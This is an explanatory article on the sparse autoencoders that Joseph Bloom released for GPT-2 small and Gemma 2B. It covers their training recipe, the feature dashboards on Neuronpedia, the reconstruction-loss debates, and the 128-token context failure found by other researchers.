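# Sparse autoencoders released by Joseph Bloom and Decode Research

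## What are these sparse autoencoders, and where can their features be seen?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal activity into parts, called features, that people may be able to recognise. One feature might respond to the names of presidents, another to short passages where somebody apologises. In February 2024 Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher, published twelve SAEs for GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model was already far behind the best ones, but interpretability researchers had studied it so heavily that it had become a standard test model. Decode Research, an organisation that Bloom cofounded, has continued to publish SAEs for newer models, and its website Neuronpedia has public pages for individual features.

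### From neurons to features

GPT-2 small splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each one. The vector passes through twelve layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running total is called the residual stream. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, chose it because interpreting the stream at one layer means interpreting the summed output of all the layers before it. Each of his SAEs takes the stream as it enters one layer, so none covers the output of the last layer. The SAE for layer 0 receives only the raw embedding of a token and its position, before any context has been added, while the one for layer 11 receives the stream after eleven layers have added to it.

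Trying to interpret a network by finding what makes each neuron respond often fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a tiny one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues suspect the cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more at nearly right angles. The small overlaps between these directions do little harm as long as few concepts are present at once.

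Bricken and colleagues tried to train models whose neurons each had a single clear meaning, by forcing the models to use very few neurons at once, but gave up on this approach. A toy case explains why. Suppose a single neuron, either on or off, helps predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with a different right answer. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model is certain there and faces a three-way guess in the rest, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two, the model always faces a two-way guess, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, and so favours a neuron that stands for two different situations. Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model as it was and decomposed its activations after training.

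Bloom's SAEs have the same basic design. The first half, the encoder, computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Here x is the activation vector of 768 numbers. The encoder subtracts b_dec, a learned vector that sits near the middle of the activations, and multiplies the result by W_enc, a matrix with one row for each feature. It then adds a separate offset for each feature, b_enc, and the ReLU function sets every negative result to zero. What comes out is f, a list of 24,576 activation strengths. That is 32 for every number in x, a ratio known as the expansion factor. The second half, the decoder, turns the list back into an approximation of the original:

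x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in the model's activation space. If only three of the 24,576 features fire, with strengths 5, 2 and 1, then x̂ is b_dec plus five times the first feature's direction, twice the second's and once the third's.

Recovering 24,576 numbers from 768 is possible only because nearly all of the 24,576 are zero, and even then solving the problem exactly is computationally intractable. An SAE computes an approximate answer with one matrix multiplication. Bricken and colleagues thought this limitation was partly an advantage, since a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the language model itself cannot use.

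Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the feature activations and pushes most of them to zero. Neither term measures whether a person can understand a feature, or whether the rebuilt vector still works inside the language model. Bloom therefore watched other numbers as well:

- **L0** is the average number of features active on a token. It runs from about 12 to 71 across the twelve SAEs.
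- **Dead features** never fire. They get no training signal from the ordinary loss, so they stay dead and waste their place. The opposite trouble is a dense feature, one that fires on more than about one token in a hundred and usually resists interpretation.
- **Reconstruction loss** is GPT-2's own prediction error when x̂ takes the place of x. The error is cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Untouched, GPT-2 small scores about 3.3, which corresponds to a typical probability of one in 27. With one of Bloom's SAEs in place it stays below 3.6.

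### Bloom, Lin and Decode Research

Bloom trained the SAEs during the winter 2023–24 cohort of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy mentored him, and funding came from Lightspeed Grants, individual donors and the regranting programme of Manifund, a charitable funding platform. He called the release "fairly informal". To see the features, people had to download files of ready-made pages, which covered only layers 2 and 10 in full and the first 5,000 features of layer 5.

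Soon after the post went up, Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who ran Neuronpedia, replied to it. Without being asked, he had computed activations for about the first 3,000 features of each layer and put them on his site, where people could browse them, comment on them and submit explanations. All 294,912 features (twelve times 24,576) were soon online. Lin did not know how Bloom wanted to be cited, so he made up the label RES-JB, for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom", which is still in use. Neuronpedia's user guide page *Sparse Autoencoder* now gives the general pattern as model, layer, description and author, so GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB is the layer-9 SAE from Bloom's set.

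According to Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Neuronpedia started in the summer of 2023 as a reference for GPT-2 small's neurons and grew into a game, with pixel art and an item shop, in which players wrote explanations of what neurons responded to. They wrote more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game addressed only one narrow research question, and Lin credits Bloom with the decision to drop it. In *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, a $250,000 funding request on Manifund, Lin wrote that all earlier grants had run out by 9 February 2024 and that he was paying for the site himself.

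*Announcing Neuronpedia* (2024) introduced the site to the public on 25 March 2024. By then, the Long-Term Future Fund had agreed to pay for a year. Lin worked on the site full-time and Bloom helped set its direction. It already had more than 600,000 feature pages, including those for Bloom's SAEs and for a set that two other researchers had trained on the outputs of GPT-2's attention layers. The announcement acknowledged that SAEs might turn out not to be useful, but argued that shared infrastructure would at least help people find that out sooner.

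Decode Research builds and operates Neuronpedia, with Ashgro Inc. as its fiscal sponsor and Lin as the site's primary contributor, according to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use*. It also hosts SAELens, a software library for training and loading SAEs. An early grant request, Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, lists Bloom, Curt Tigges and Lin as the organisation's people. Bloom has since left. His author profile, *Joseph Bloom*, says he "previously" cofounded Decode Research, and he now runs the Model Transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

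### Reading a feature dashboard

Neuronpedia's page for a feature is called a dashboard, after a layout that Anthropic devised and Callum McDougall reproduced as free software. In his first reply to Bloom, Lin picked out the dashboard for 5-RES-JB:1681, which is feature 1,681 of the layer-5 SAE and concerns *Star Wars*.

The main part of any dashboard is a list of top activations, the passages from a fixed sample of text on which the feature fired most strongly. The dashboard also shows the output tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. These come from multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that GPT-2 uses to turn its final vector into scores for the next token. For feature 1681, Neuronpedia lists "Kenobi" (0.95) and "Awakens" (0.94) as the most promoted tokens, followed by a trademark sign, "Odyssey", "Adventures", "trilogy" and "Rebels". The suppressed tokens, such as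 "onym" and "uckland", are fragments with no evident theme. The numbers are useful for little beyond ranking tokens, because the calculation skips whatever layers 5 to 11 would do with the feature before the output. The page also gives the feature's density, the share of tokens on which it fires, as 0.026%.

Language models wrote the short English explanations at the top of the page. GPT-3.5 Turbo's version is "words related to the Star Wars franchise", and GPT-4o mini's is nearly the same. The method comes from OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. A model receives passages with the feature's activation strength marked on every token, and writes a phrase that fits the pattern. To score the phrase, a model given the explanation but not the activations predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted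 and real activations, which Neuronpedia reports on a scale up to 100. Lin submitted an explanation of feature 1681 that scored 96.

That is a very high score, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. In a request to Manifund, Lin explains that the scorer uses the top known activating text, where a plausible explanation is most likely to look right. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that this kind of scoring rewards explanations that are too broad. For example, a feature might fire on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" covers every real case, and its false alarms barely show unless the test passages include plenty of other uses of "stop". OpenAI similarly warned that an explanation from its own method can score well and still fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, since it only describes a correlation. Lin also chose this feature as a showpiece.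 Of the 307,200 neurons that OpenAI explained, only a little over 1,000 reached 0.8.

A second *Star Wars* feature, number 14057 of the layer-0 SAE, shows how an explanation can sound more exact but be wrong. Neuronpedia displays a general explanation from GPT-3.5, about characters and terms from the franchise, and a more specific one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about references to "Jedi", particularly in "Return of the Jedi". But the layer-0 SAE receives only a token and its position, so the feature cannot depend on whether "Return of the" came before. Claude's explanation presumably describes the sample passages fairly, but it wrongly implies that the feature responds to context.

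Explanations of one feature can also contradict each other. For feature 3553 in an SAE that Bloom later trained on Google's Gemma 2B, Neuronpedia lists "names of places or locations" from GPT-4o and a phrase about economic agreements or negotiations from GPT-4o mini. In May 2025 the site introduced a revised method that asks the explaining model to leave out padding such as "phrases related to". The method also shows the model the tokens that a feature promotes, which should help with features whose effect on the output is clearer than their trigger, though older explanations remain on the site.

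### What a sample of three million tokens leaves out

Everything on a dashboard depends on the text used to make it, which for Bloom's set was 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 3,145,728 tokens. (The number of prompts happens to equal the number of features per SAE.) At a density of 0.026%, the *Star Wars* feature would fire about 818 times in that text, which is plenty. Bloom thought that most features in a healthy SAE fire between once in 100,000 tokens and once in 1,000, and a feature at the rare end would fire only about 31 times. Those 31 firings may well come from fewer than 31 passages, since a topic that appears once in a text tends to come up again.

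More recent dashboards use more text. Those that Neuronpedia hosts for Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, use 392,802 prompts of 256 tokens each, about 32 times as much text.

| How often the feature fires | Expected firings, Bloom's GPT-2 set | Expected firings, Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 tokens | 3,146 | 100,557 |
| Once in 10,000 | 315 | 10,056 |
| Once in 100,000 | 31 | 1,006 |
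| Once in 1,000,000 | 3 | 101 |

In the bottom row, chance alone would leave about 4% of features with no examples in the smaller sample. Bloom accepted that the sample was too small for rare features, though he said they all seemed to show some activations, if not always strong ones.

The other problem is that dashboards put the strongest activations first, which a larger sample doesn't fix. Bloom warned in the release post that these "can be very misleading" and invited readers to look for cases. He pointed to Berkson's paradox, in which selecting on a high total creates patterns that the full population lacks. If a feature fires moderately on the titles of film franchises in general, and more strongly when the text also mentions spaceships, its top twenty passages might all be about *Star Wars*, and any human or machine reading them would label it a *Star Wars* feature. This could be true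 of feature 1681, because although "Kenobi" is specific to *Star Wars*, "Odyssey", "Adventures", "trilogy" and the trademark signs would suit almost any franchise.

It is also unclear how much the weak activations matter. One commenter on Bloom's post observed that the features that fire most weakly on a passage usually make no sense for it, and wondered whether they were just noise. Bloom guessed that they matter in particular cases where nuance is important, but called this a weak prediction.

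The practical remedy is to test a feature on new text. Neuronpedia runs GPT-2 and the SAEs on its own servers, so a visitor can type in a sentence and see how strongly the feature fires on each token. For feature 1681, an obvious test is a few sentences about *Star Trek* or *Indiana Jones*. *Announcing Neuronpedia* called such tests crucial for checking whether a researcher has understood a feature. A visitor can also enter a passage and see which features fire on it, with a filter to hide the dense ones.

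The data are open for work on many features at once. Adding "/api/feature/" to a dashboard's address, straight after the site's name, returns its contents in a form that programs can use. When Lin published the site's code in March 2025, he also released more than four terabytes of data: over 60 million features and other units from 11 models, with more than 50 million explanations. By October 2026 the total had passed five terabytes. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's page for GPT-2 small still included Bloom's twelve SAEs, along with a second set of his from July 2024. It also included GPT-2's ordinary neurons, the site's original subject, which Neuronpedia had brought back that month as part of a release of 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

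## How were the GPT-2 small autoencoders trained, and how accurate are they?

Bloom trained all twelve SAEs with the same recipe, which he described in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* and in *GPT2-Small-SAEs*, the description that accompanies the downloadable weights. He ran GPT-2 small on passages from OpenWebText, an open imitation of the web pages OpenAI collected to train GPT-2, and recorded the residual stream as it entered the chosen layer. He trained each SAE on 300 million tokens.

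| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Features | 768 × 32 = 24,576 |
| L1 coefficient | 0.00008 |
| Learning rate | 0.0004 |
| Training tokens | 300 million |
| Passage length | 128 tokens |
| Shuffled buffer | about 500,000 tokens |

The L1 coefficient scales the L1 penalty, and the learning rate sets the size of each weight update. Each SAE has about 38 million weights, so the twelve together have more than three times as many as GPT-2 small.

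GPT-2 small accepts up to 1,024 tokens at once. In *MATS SAE Training*, the guide to his training code, Bloom wrote that using the model's full context length seemed better in theory, but that 128 tokens took less compute. The shorter context caused the most serious problem anyone found in the SAEs.

Bloom used the buffer because tokens from the same passage have related activations, and a batch full of them would be repetitive. He filled it with activations from many passages, shuffled them, and drew batches from it, refilling and reshuffling whenever half had been used. Neel Nanda, one of his mentors, had adopted this design after being advised to keep tokens from the same prompt apart. OpenWebText is so large that Bloom never used an activation twice, so he did not worry about overfitting and evaluated the SAEs on newly drawn passages.

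### Twenty hours down to three

A week before the release, Bloom needed about 20 hours on an A6000 graphics card, which cost perhaps $10, to train an SAE with 50,000 features on a billion tokens. The new recipe took about three hours, which at the same hourly rate comes to $1.50 per SAE, or $18 for the set. He reported similar accuracy and sparsity with both recipes.

Most of the time saved came from training an SAE with half as many features on 30% as many tokens. That is 15% of the original work, which would reduce 20 hours to three. Bloom credited three changes with allowing a smaller SAE to do as well with less training.

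The first was learning-rate warm-up, which Arthur Conmy, his other mentor, had found to help. Training starts with a very low learning rate and gradually raises it to its full value, over 5,000 steps in the guide's example. Large adjustments to a freshly initialised SAE can push a feature so far negative that it never fires again.

The second was the starting value of b_dec, the offset that the encoder and decoder share. Bloom set it to the geometric median of a sample of activations, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The mean minimises the total squared distance, so a few extreme activations can shift it more. In some of his SAEs, b_dec finished training closer to the geometric median than to the mean, which suggests that the median is a sensible starting point. But he thought the mean was "possibly just as good", and it is quicker to compute.

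### Ghost gradients and a misplaced ReLU

The third change, which Bloom initially thought was the most important, was ghost gradients, a way to revive dead features. A dead feature gets no training signal because its value just before the ReLU is negative on every token, so small changes to that value leave the ReLU's output at zero.

Bloom's earlier method, resampling, reinitialised dead features three times during a run. The loss jumped each time and needed a long stretch of further training to settle. Ghost gradients act continuously instead. The January edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes the procedure:

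1. Compute the SAE's ordinary error, x − x̂.
2. Run the SAE again with only the dead features, using exp(h) where the ReLU would normally be.
3. Rescale the result to half the length of the error vector.
4. Measure the squared difference between this result and the error, rescale it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

The exponential is positive and rises with h even when h is far below zero, so training always has a gradient to use. Since step 3 keeps the dead features' output shorter than the error they are meant to correct, training tends to push h up until the feature fires again. Anthropic treated a feature as dead if it had not fired for 2 million tokens. Bloom waited 5,000 steps, or about 20 million tokens at the guide's batch size of 4,096.

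Within a day of the release, someone noticed that Bloom's code computed exp(ReLU(h)) instead of exp(h). When h is negative, exp(ReLU(h)) is always 1, so the exponential did not supply the gradient it was meant to. The extra loss could still change a dead feature's decoder direction, but it could not push the feature towards firing.

Bloom then ran ablations, changing one part of the training setup at a time. He concluded that the later layers had few dead features mainly because he had reduced the number of features. He had done this just after adding ghost gradients, so they seemed to have caused the improvement. A correct version of ghost gradients did lower the number of dead features further, and he said he would add it to the library. His post still credits ghost gradients with the low proportion of dead features, although his correction contradicts this.

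Anthropic also soon stopped using ghost gradients. It found that a bug in its implementation treated every feature as dead at the start of training, and that this improved the training loss. By the March 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, other changes had made several of its earlier training tricks unnecessary. A later Anthropic recipe uses neither ghost gradients nor resampling, because fewer than 1% of features are dead at the end of training.

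### The results by layer

Four of the twelve SAEs show the range:

| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | Sum of feature activations | Features alive | GPT-2's loss with the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.24 | 4.58 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 25.75 | 74.96 | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 65.47 | 167.35 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.16 | 270.13 | 100% | 3.57 |
| No SAE | | | | | 3.3 |

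Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Bloom calculated it without first subtracting the mean activation, which overstates the share. He corrected the calculation for two layers and got very similar numbers.

Variance explained is an imperfect measure of how much an SAE's errors harm GPT-2's predictions. The layer-11 SAE explains slightly more variance than the layer-8 SAE but raises the loss nearly twice as much. A small error can raise the loss a lot if it falls in a direction that the rest of the model uses.

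In the summary at the top of his post, Bloom gave an L0 of 5 for the first layer, but his table lists 12.24. The table is probably right. He may have mistakenly taken the 5 from the sum of activations, which is 4.58 in that row.

Bloom described the set as having very few dead features, mainly in the early layers. Across all twelve SAEs, about 17,900 features (6%) are dead. Almost all of them are in layers 0 to 3, where 14% to 20% of each SAE's features are dead. The SAEs for later layers have almost no dead features, but their reconstructions are worse, and Bloom suggested in his training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, that these layers might need larger SAEs.

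The training report also includes the CE score, which is the share of the loss increase from deleting an activation that is avoided by using the SAE's reconstruction instead. Bloom warned that this score makes residual-stream SAEs look better than they are. Deleting the residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far, so almost any reconstruction scores well. If the deletion left GPT-2 assigning equal probability to all 50,257 possible tokens, the loss would be about 10.8, and the layer-11 SAE would score 96% despite having the worst loss of the twelve.

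### One L1 coefficient for twelve layers

L0 rises from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9. Either the later activations contain more features at once, or the fixed L1 coefficient had less effect as the activations grew. The activations do grow, because every layer adds to the residual stream.

Suppose that a later layer's activations are exactly like an earlier layer's but *a* times as long. The SAE can reproduce them by multiplying every feature's strength by *a*, provided the feature directions keep a fixed length. The sum of activations S then becomes *a*S. The error vector also grows by *a*, so the squared error R becomes *a*²R. What this does to the balance between the two terms depends on whether the training code rescales R first. Call the L1 coefficient λ:

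| Treatment of the squared error | Training loss after the growth | Effective L1 coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| None | *a*²R + λ*a*S | λ/*a* |
| Divided by the variance V | R/V + λ*a*S | λ*a* |
| Divided by the length N | *a*R/N + λ*a*S | λ |

In the second row, V grows by *a*² and cancels the growth in R. In the third, N grows by *a*, so both terms grow equally and their balance stays the same. With *a* = 10, the same setting would give an effective coefficient of 0.000008, 0.0008 or 0.00008, depending on the row, so the largest would be 100 times the smallest.

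People who discussed the post disagreed about which row applied. Georg Lang's explanation matched the first row. He told Bloom that the reconstruction term grows quadratically and the L1 term only linearly, so the sparsity pressure was weaker in later layers. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, commented that Bloom divided the squared error by the variance, which would make the pressure stronger in later layers.

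A third commenter quoted the line of code, which divides by the length of the activation vector after subtracting the mean (the square root of the sum of the squared, centred activations). The commenter asked why the square root was there. The square root puts the code in the third row, so if that line produced the released SAEs, longer activations alone did not change the pressure towards sparsity. *Jbloom's workspace*, a public log of Bloom's training runs, lists the normalisation of four later layer-3 runs as "variance", but that label could also cover division by the square root.

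The results fit the third row fairly well. Between layers 0 and 1, the sum of feature activations grows ninefold, from 4.58 to 41.04, while L0 only rises from 12.24 to 14.68. A large change in the effective coefficient should have changed L0 much more, although the two layers also differ in content. Bloom noticed a problem with Lang's explanation. Less pressure towards sparsity should make reconstruction easier, but variance explained mostly falls in later layers. So the rise in L0 probably reflects something about GPT-2, perhaps that its later layers represent more things at once.

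The coefficient of 0.00008 also can't be compared directly with those used in other code, because it depends on how the loss is defined. Marks pointed out that he and Bloom both averaged the squared error over the numbers in the vector, whereas it is usually summed. With the sum, the equivalent coefficient would be 768 times larger, about 0.06. Anthropic's later recipe suggests 5, but it defines the loss differently again. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* also treats the loss's inconsistency across layers as a flaw in the original SAE design and proposes a normalisation to correct it.

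### Is an increase of 0.3 large?

Bloom called his reconstruction scores "pretty good" because GPT-2's loss stayed below 3.6. One commenter objected that a 0.3 increase in loss is large. It is roughly the difference in loss between the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text. The increase came from inserting a single SAE. With all twelve inserted, the errors might add up or even compound.

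Another participant thought the comparison was probably about right, but noted that the numbers came from different texts and tokenizers. There was also no smaller GPT-2 to compare with. The objection applies best to layer 11, where the increase is 0.27. The increase is about 0.15 for layers 4 to 9 and 0.02 for layer 0.

Bloom largely conceded the point. He said the scores were good compared with his previous results, but it bothered him "quite a bit" that SAEs did not recover more of the model's performance. He had not tried using several SAEs at once, though he had seen errors from early layers carry over into later ones. He compared this to DNA sequencing, where one or two wrong letters can kill the bacterium that receives the gene.

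The discussion then turned to whether the loss matters if the goal is to explain a narrow task or monitor a model. The objector thought it did, because almost any method can reconstruct the activations perfectly on a narrow enough set of texts, even if its "features" have nothing to do with how the model works. An SAE that captures the variables the model really uses should hold up on all kinds of text. The other side replied that explanations of narrow tasks had sometimes generalised well, and that a language model might be a huge collection of crude rules of thumb, with no small set of general algorithms to find. Neither side had evidence to settle this, but Wes Gurnee's study the following month made the errors look worse by showing that they hurt GPT-2 more than random errors of the same size.

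Other SAEs had the same problem. According to *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025), when Gao and colleagues inserted an SAE into GPT-4 in 2024, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

### The 128-token limit

Marks also tried to reproduce the results with his own code, on two layers that he picked more or less at random. His L0 and L1 figures roughly matched Bloom's, but the losses were far higher:

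| GPT-2's loss with the SAE | Layer 1 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom | 3.33 | 3.45 |
| Marks, first attempt | 5.95 | 4.29 |
| Marks, on OpenWebText | 6.45 | 4.38 |

At a loss of 5.95, the model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of about one in 380, compared with one in 28 at a loss of 3.33. Marks thought the bug was equally likely to be in his code or in Bloom's. Bloom reran his evaluation, got much the same results as before, and estimated an 80% chance of a simple bug. He suspected padding tokens, then a difference in how the two codebases handled b_dec, but withdrew the second idea when it didn't explain all the cases.

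Logan Riggs found that the results differed because Bloom had evaluated the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, the length used in training, while Marks had used passages of any length. When Marks cut his to 128 tokens, he got Bloom's results. Both sets of numbers were correct, but Marks warned that anyone who used the SAEs on ordinary inputs would see things "go off the rails pretty quickly". He suggested reporting the loss for both lengths.

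An SAE that Marks had trained on a small Pythia model, also with at most 128 tokens, did not break down on longer passages. The likely reason is that the two models encode position differently. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's own vector at the start. Training an SAE on 128-token passages leaves out the other 896 position vectors. Pythia instead uses rotary embeddings, which rotate vectors inside the attention layers and add no position vectors to the residual stream. Its residual stream at token 500 may therefore differ much less from the SAE's training data. Marks also mentioned that his training differed in using passages of varying length.

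Evan Anders, a physics postdoc, and Bloom published a fuller test on 27 February 2024. They ran 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText through GPT-2 in contexts of 1,024 tokens. The SAEs behaved normally up to position 128. Beyond that, the number of active features, the reconstruction error and GPT-2's loss all rose sharply. Performance at late positions was worst in layers 1 to 4, while the last layers continued to perform well until about token 200.

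Position vectors are almost certainly the main problem at layer 0, where the SAE receives only a token vector and a position vector. They explain the problem less fully at later layers, where the activations are about ten times as large and the position vector is a small part of them. Someone suggested leaving the position vector out of the SAE's input and adding it back afterwards, which would test the idea directly, but Anders and Bloom had not done this.

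They also tested what happens when one SAE feeds into another, using only the first 100 tokens. Replacing an early layer's activations usually made later SAEs less accurate. The layer 9 SAE did badly whichever earlier layer they replaced, and the layer 3 SAE did especially badly when they replaced layer 2. This supports the worry that errors accumulate, although they did not measure the loss with all twelve SAEs in place.

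SAEs in late layers hurt accuracy more on one reading test, and SAEs in early layers hurt it more on another. In LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. GPT-2 small got 26.6% of 1,000 questions right. SAEs in early layers hardly changed that score, while those in late layers lowered it noticeably. In the Children's Book Test, the model fills a gap in a sentence after reading the twenty sentences before it, so the input is usually well over 128 tokens. GPT-2 small scored 41.9%. With an SAE in an early layer it scored about 0%, and with one in a later layer it kept roughly two-thirds of its accuracy.

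One reader took these results as further evidence that SAEs fail on data even slightly unlike their training data, which would be a serious weakness in a tool for detecting a model that starts to misbehave in new circumstances. Someone pointed out in reply that unusual behaviour need not involve unusual activations. The LAMBADA results give some support to that reply, at least for the early layers. LAMBADA's passages come from novels, which are quite unlike web pages, yet the early SAEs worked far better on them than on long contexts.

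## What did the Gemma releases and Decode Research's later releases change?

Bloom's first twelve SAEs each have 24,576 features, so they cannot be used to compare SAEs of different sizes at the same layer. To make that comparison, he trained eight more on the residual stream as it enters layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They differ only in width, which doubles at each step from 768 features to 98,304. In the model card, *Feature Splitting SAEs*, posted under his username, jbloom, he described the method as identical to that of the first set.

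In feature splitting, several narrow features in a large SAE replace one broad feature in a small one. A small SAE might have a single feature for numbers, while a large one has separate features for years and prices.

The CE scores and training times below come from Bloom's public training log, under the username jbloom. The increase in GPT-2's loss is an estimate that assumes its usual loss is 3.3. It is measured in nats, the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms.

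| Features | CE score | Increase in loss (nats) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 89.6% | 0.83 | 1 h 59 min |
| 1,536 | 93.2% | 0.54 | 2 h 3 min |
| 3,072 | 95.3% | 0.38 | 2 h 13 min |
| 6,144 | 96.6% | 0.27 | 2 h 17 min |
| 12,288 | 97.3% | 0.21 | 2 h 30 min |
| 24,576 | 97.8% | 0.18 | 3 h 16 min |
| 49,152 | 97.9% | 0.17 | 4 h 23 min |
| 98,304 | 98.2% | 0.15 | 7 h 5 min |

The first doubling of width removed about 0.29 nats of extra loss and the last only 0.02. The sum of feature activations also fell, from 170 at 1,536 features to 146 at 98,304, so the widest SAE was more accurate with less total activation. The errors of the small SAEs come from the L1 penalty as well as from their limited width. Without the penalty, 1,536 features would be enough to copy the input perfectly, with one feature for the positive part and one for the negative part of each of its 768 numbers. The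 activations needed for that copy would incur too large a penalty.

The series covers only one layer and has the same 128-token limit as the first set. Each SAE was trained on 300 million tokens regardless of width, which may be too few for the widest ones. A feature that fires once in a million tokens would fire only about 300 times during training, and feature splitting produces more of these narrow features.

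### A quick set for Gemma 2B

Bloom released SAEs for Gemma 2B in May 2024, according to the date on Neuronpedia's *Gemma-2B* page. The model is about twenty times as large as GPT-2 small, and Google had published it three months earlier. Gemma 2B is easy to confuse with Gemma 2 2B, a model from the next generation. An SAE for one cannot accept the other's activations, because Gemma 2B represents each token with 2,048 numbers and Gemma 2 2B uses 2,304.

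Bloom had introduced the GPT-2 set in a long post. He announced the Gemma set on its model card, *Gemma 2b Residual Stream SAEs*, on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models. There he called the release "quick and dirty", said its purpose was to unblock researchers, and warned that nobody had studied the SAEs extensively. Each SAE has 16,384 features, an expansion factor of 8.

| Layer | Gemma's own loss | Loss with the SAE | CE score | L0 | Dead features |
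|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.647 | 2.732 | 99.1% | 54 | about 2,500 |
| 6 | 2.647 | 3.103 | 95.33% | 53 | up to 7,000 |
| 12 | 2.563 | 2.96 | 95.99% | 52 | under 200 |

Bloom thought all three were probably under-trained. The L0 figures are averages, and most tokens activate fewer features than the average while a few activate far more. Gemma's own loss should not depend on which layer's SAE he was testing, so the lower figure for layer 12 presumably comes from a different sample of text. That 0.084 gap is as large as the increase in loss at layer 0, so small differences between the rows mean little.

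For training, Bloom mostly followed the recipe that Anthropic had published in April 2024, which minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and ‖dᵢ‖ is its length. In Anthropic's earlier recipe, every direction had length 1. If the lengths were free and the penalty depended only on the activations, halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty without changing the output. Multiplying each activation by ‖dᵢ‖ in the penalty prevents this. Anthropic considered the free lengths and the new penalty its most important change.

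The recipe also multiplies all activations by a constant so that their average length is the square root of the number of dimensions, about 45 for Gemma 2B. This gives the L1 coefficient a more consistent meaning across models and layers, which had been in dispute for the GPT-2 set. Bloom applied this scaling to layer 12 but not to layers 0 and 6, so anyone using the layer-12 SAE has to scale Gemma's activations the same way.

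For layer 6 he also raised the learning rate tenfold to see whether L0 would fall sooner. It did, but up to 43% of the features died, and he thought this had probably made the reconstruction worse. Comparing this SAE with the one for layer 12 does not isolate the effect of the learning rate, because the two SAEs also differ in scaling and in the activations they were trained on.

The training contexts also became longer. According to Bloom's *6-RES-JB* page on Neuronpedia, he trained the layer-6 SAE on 1,024-token contexts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The contexts for GPT-2 were 128 tokens long, and its SAEs broke down beyond that length. Gemma's rotary embeddings also made it less prone to this problem.

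About two months later Bloom added SAEs for layers 10 and 17 to the repository, jbloom's *Gemma-2b-Residual-Stream-SAEs*, which then covered five of Gemma's 18 layers. He did not add figures for the new SAEs to the model card. The layer numbers are not quite comparable with those of the GPT-2 set, because the Gemma SAEs take the residual stream as it leaves a layer and the GPT-2 SAEs take it as it enters. The input to Gemma's layer-0 SAE therefore includes some context from earlier tokens, unlike the input to GPT-2's.

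Bloom followed this set with a single SAE for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B, which Google had trained further to follow requests. The SAE takes the stream leaving layer 12 as input and has 16,384 features, an L0 of 58, fewer than 500 dead features and a CE score of 98.13%. On its card, Hugging Face's *Gemma 2b*, Bloom told users not to trust the accompanying file of feature densities because it was based on too few samples. He trained the SAE on OpenWebText, whose web pages contain few exchanges between a user and an assistant, so it probably missed much of what makes the instruction-tuned model different.

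Neuronpedia still has dashboards for the base model's SAEs, but it marks Gemma 2B as unlisted and no longer runs it. Visitors can read the top activations but cannot search for features by entering new text.

### What a CE score of 95.33% means

The layer-6 SAE scores 0.9533, but it still raises Gemma's loss from 2.647 to 3.103, an increase of 0.456 nats. The score means that this is 4.67% of the increase from deleting the activation, which must therefore be 0.456 / 0.0467, or about 9.8 nats. Deletion would then put Gemma's loss at about 12.4, close to the 12.45 (ln 256,000) it would get by guessing uniformly among its 256,000 possible tokens. The score therefore measures the SAE against roughly random guessing.

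The damage is easier to judge from perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Gemma's perplexity is 14.1 on its own, so predicting the next token is about as hard as choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. With the SAE, perplexity rises to 22.3, an increase of 58% (e^0.456 ≈ 1.58).

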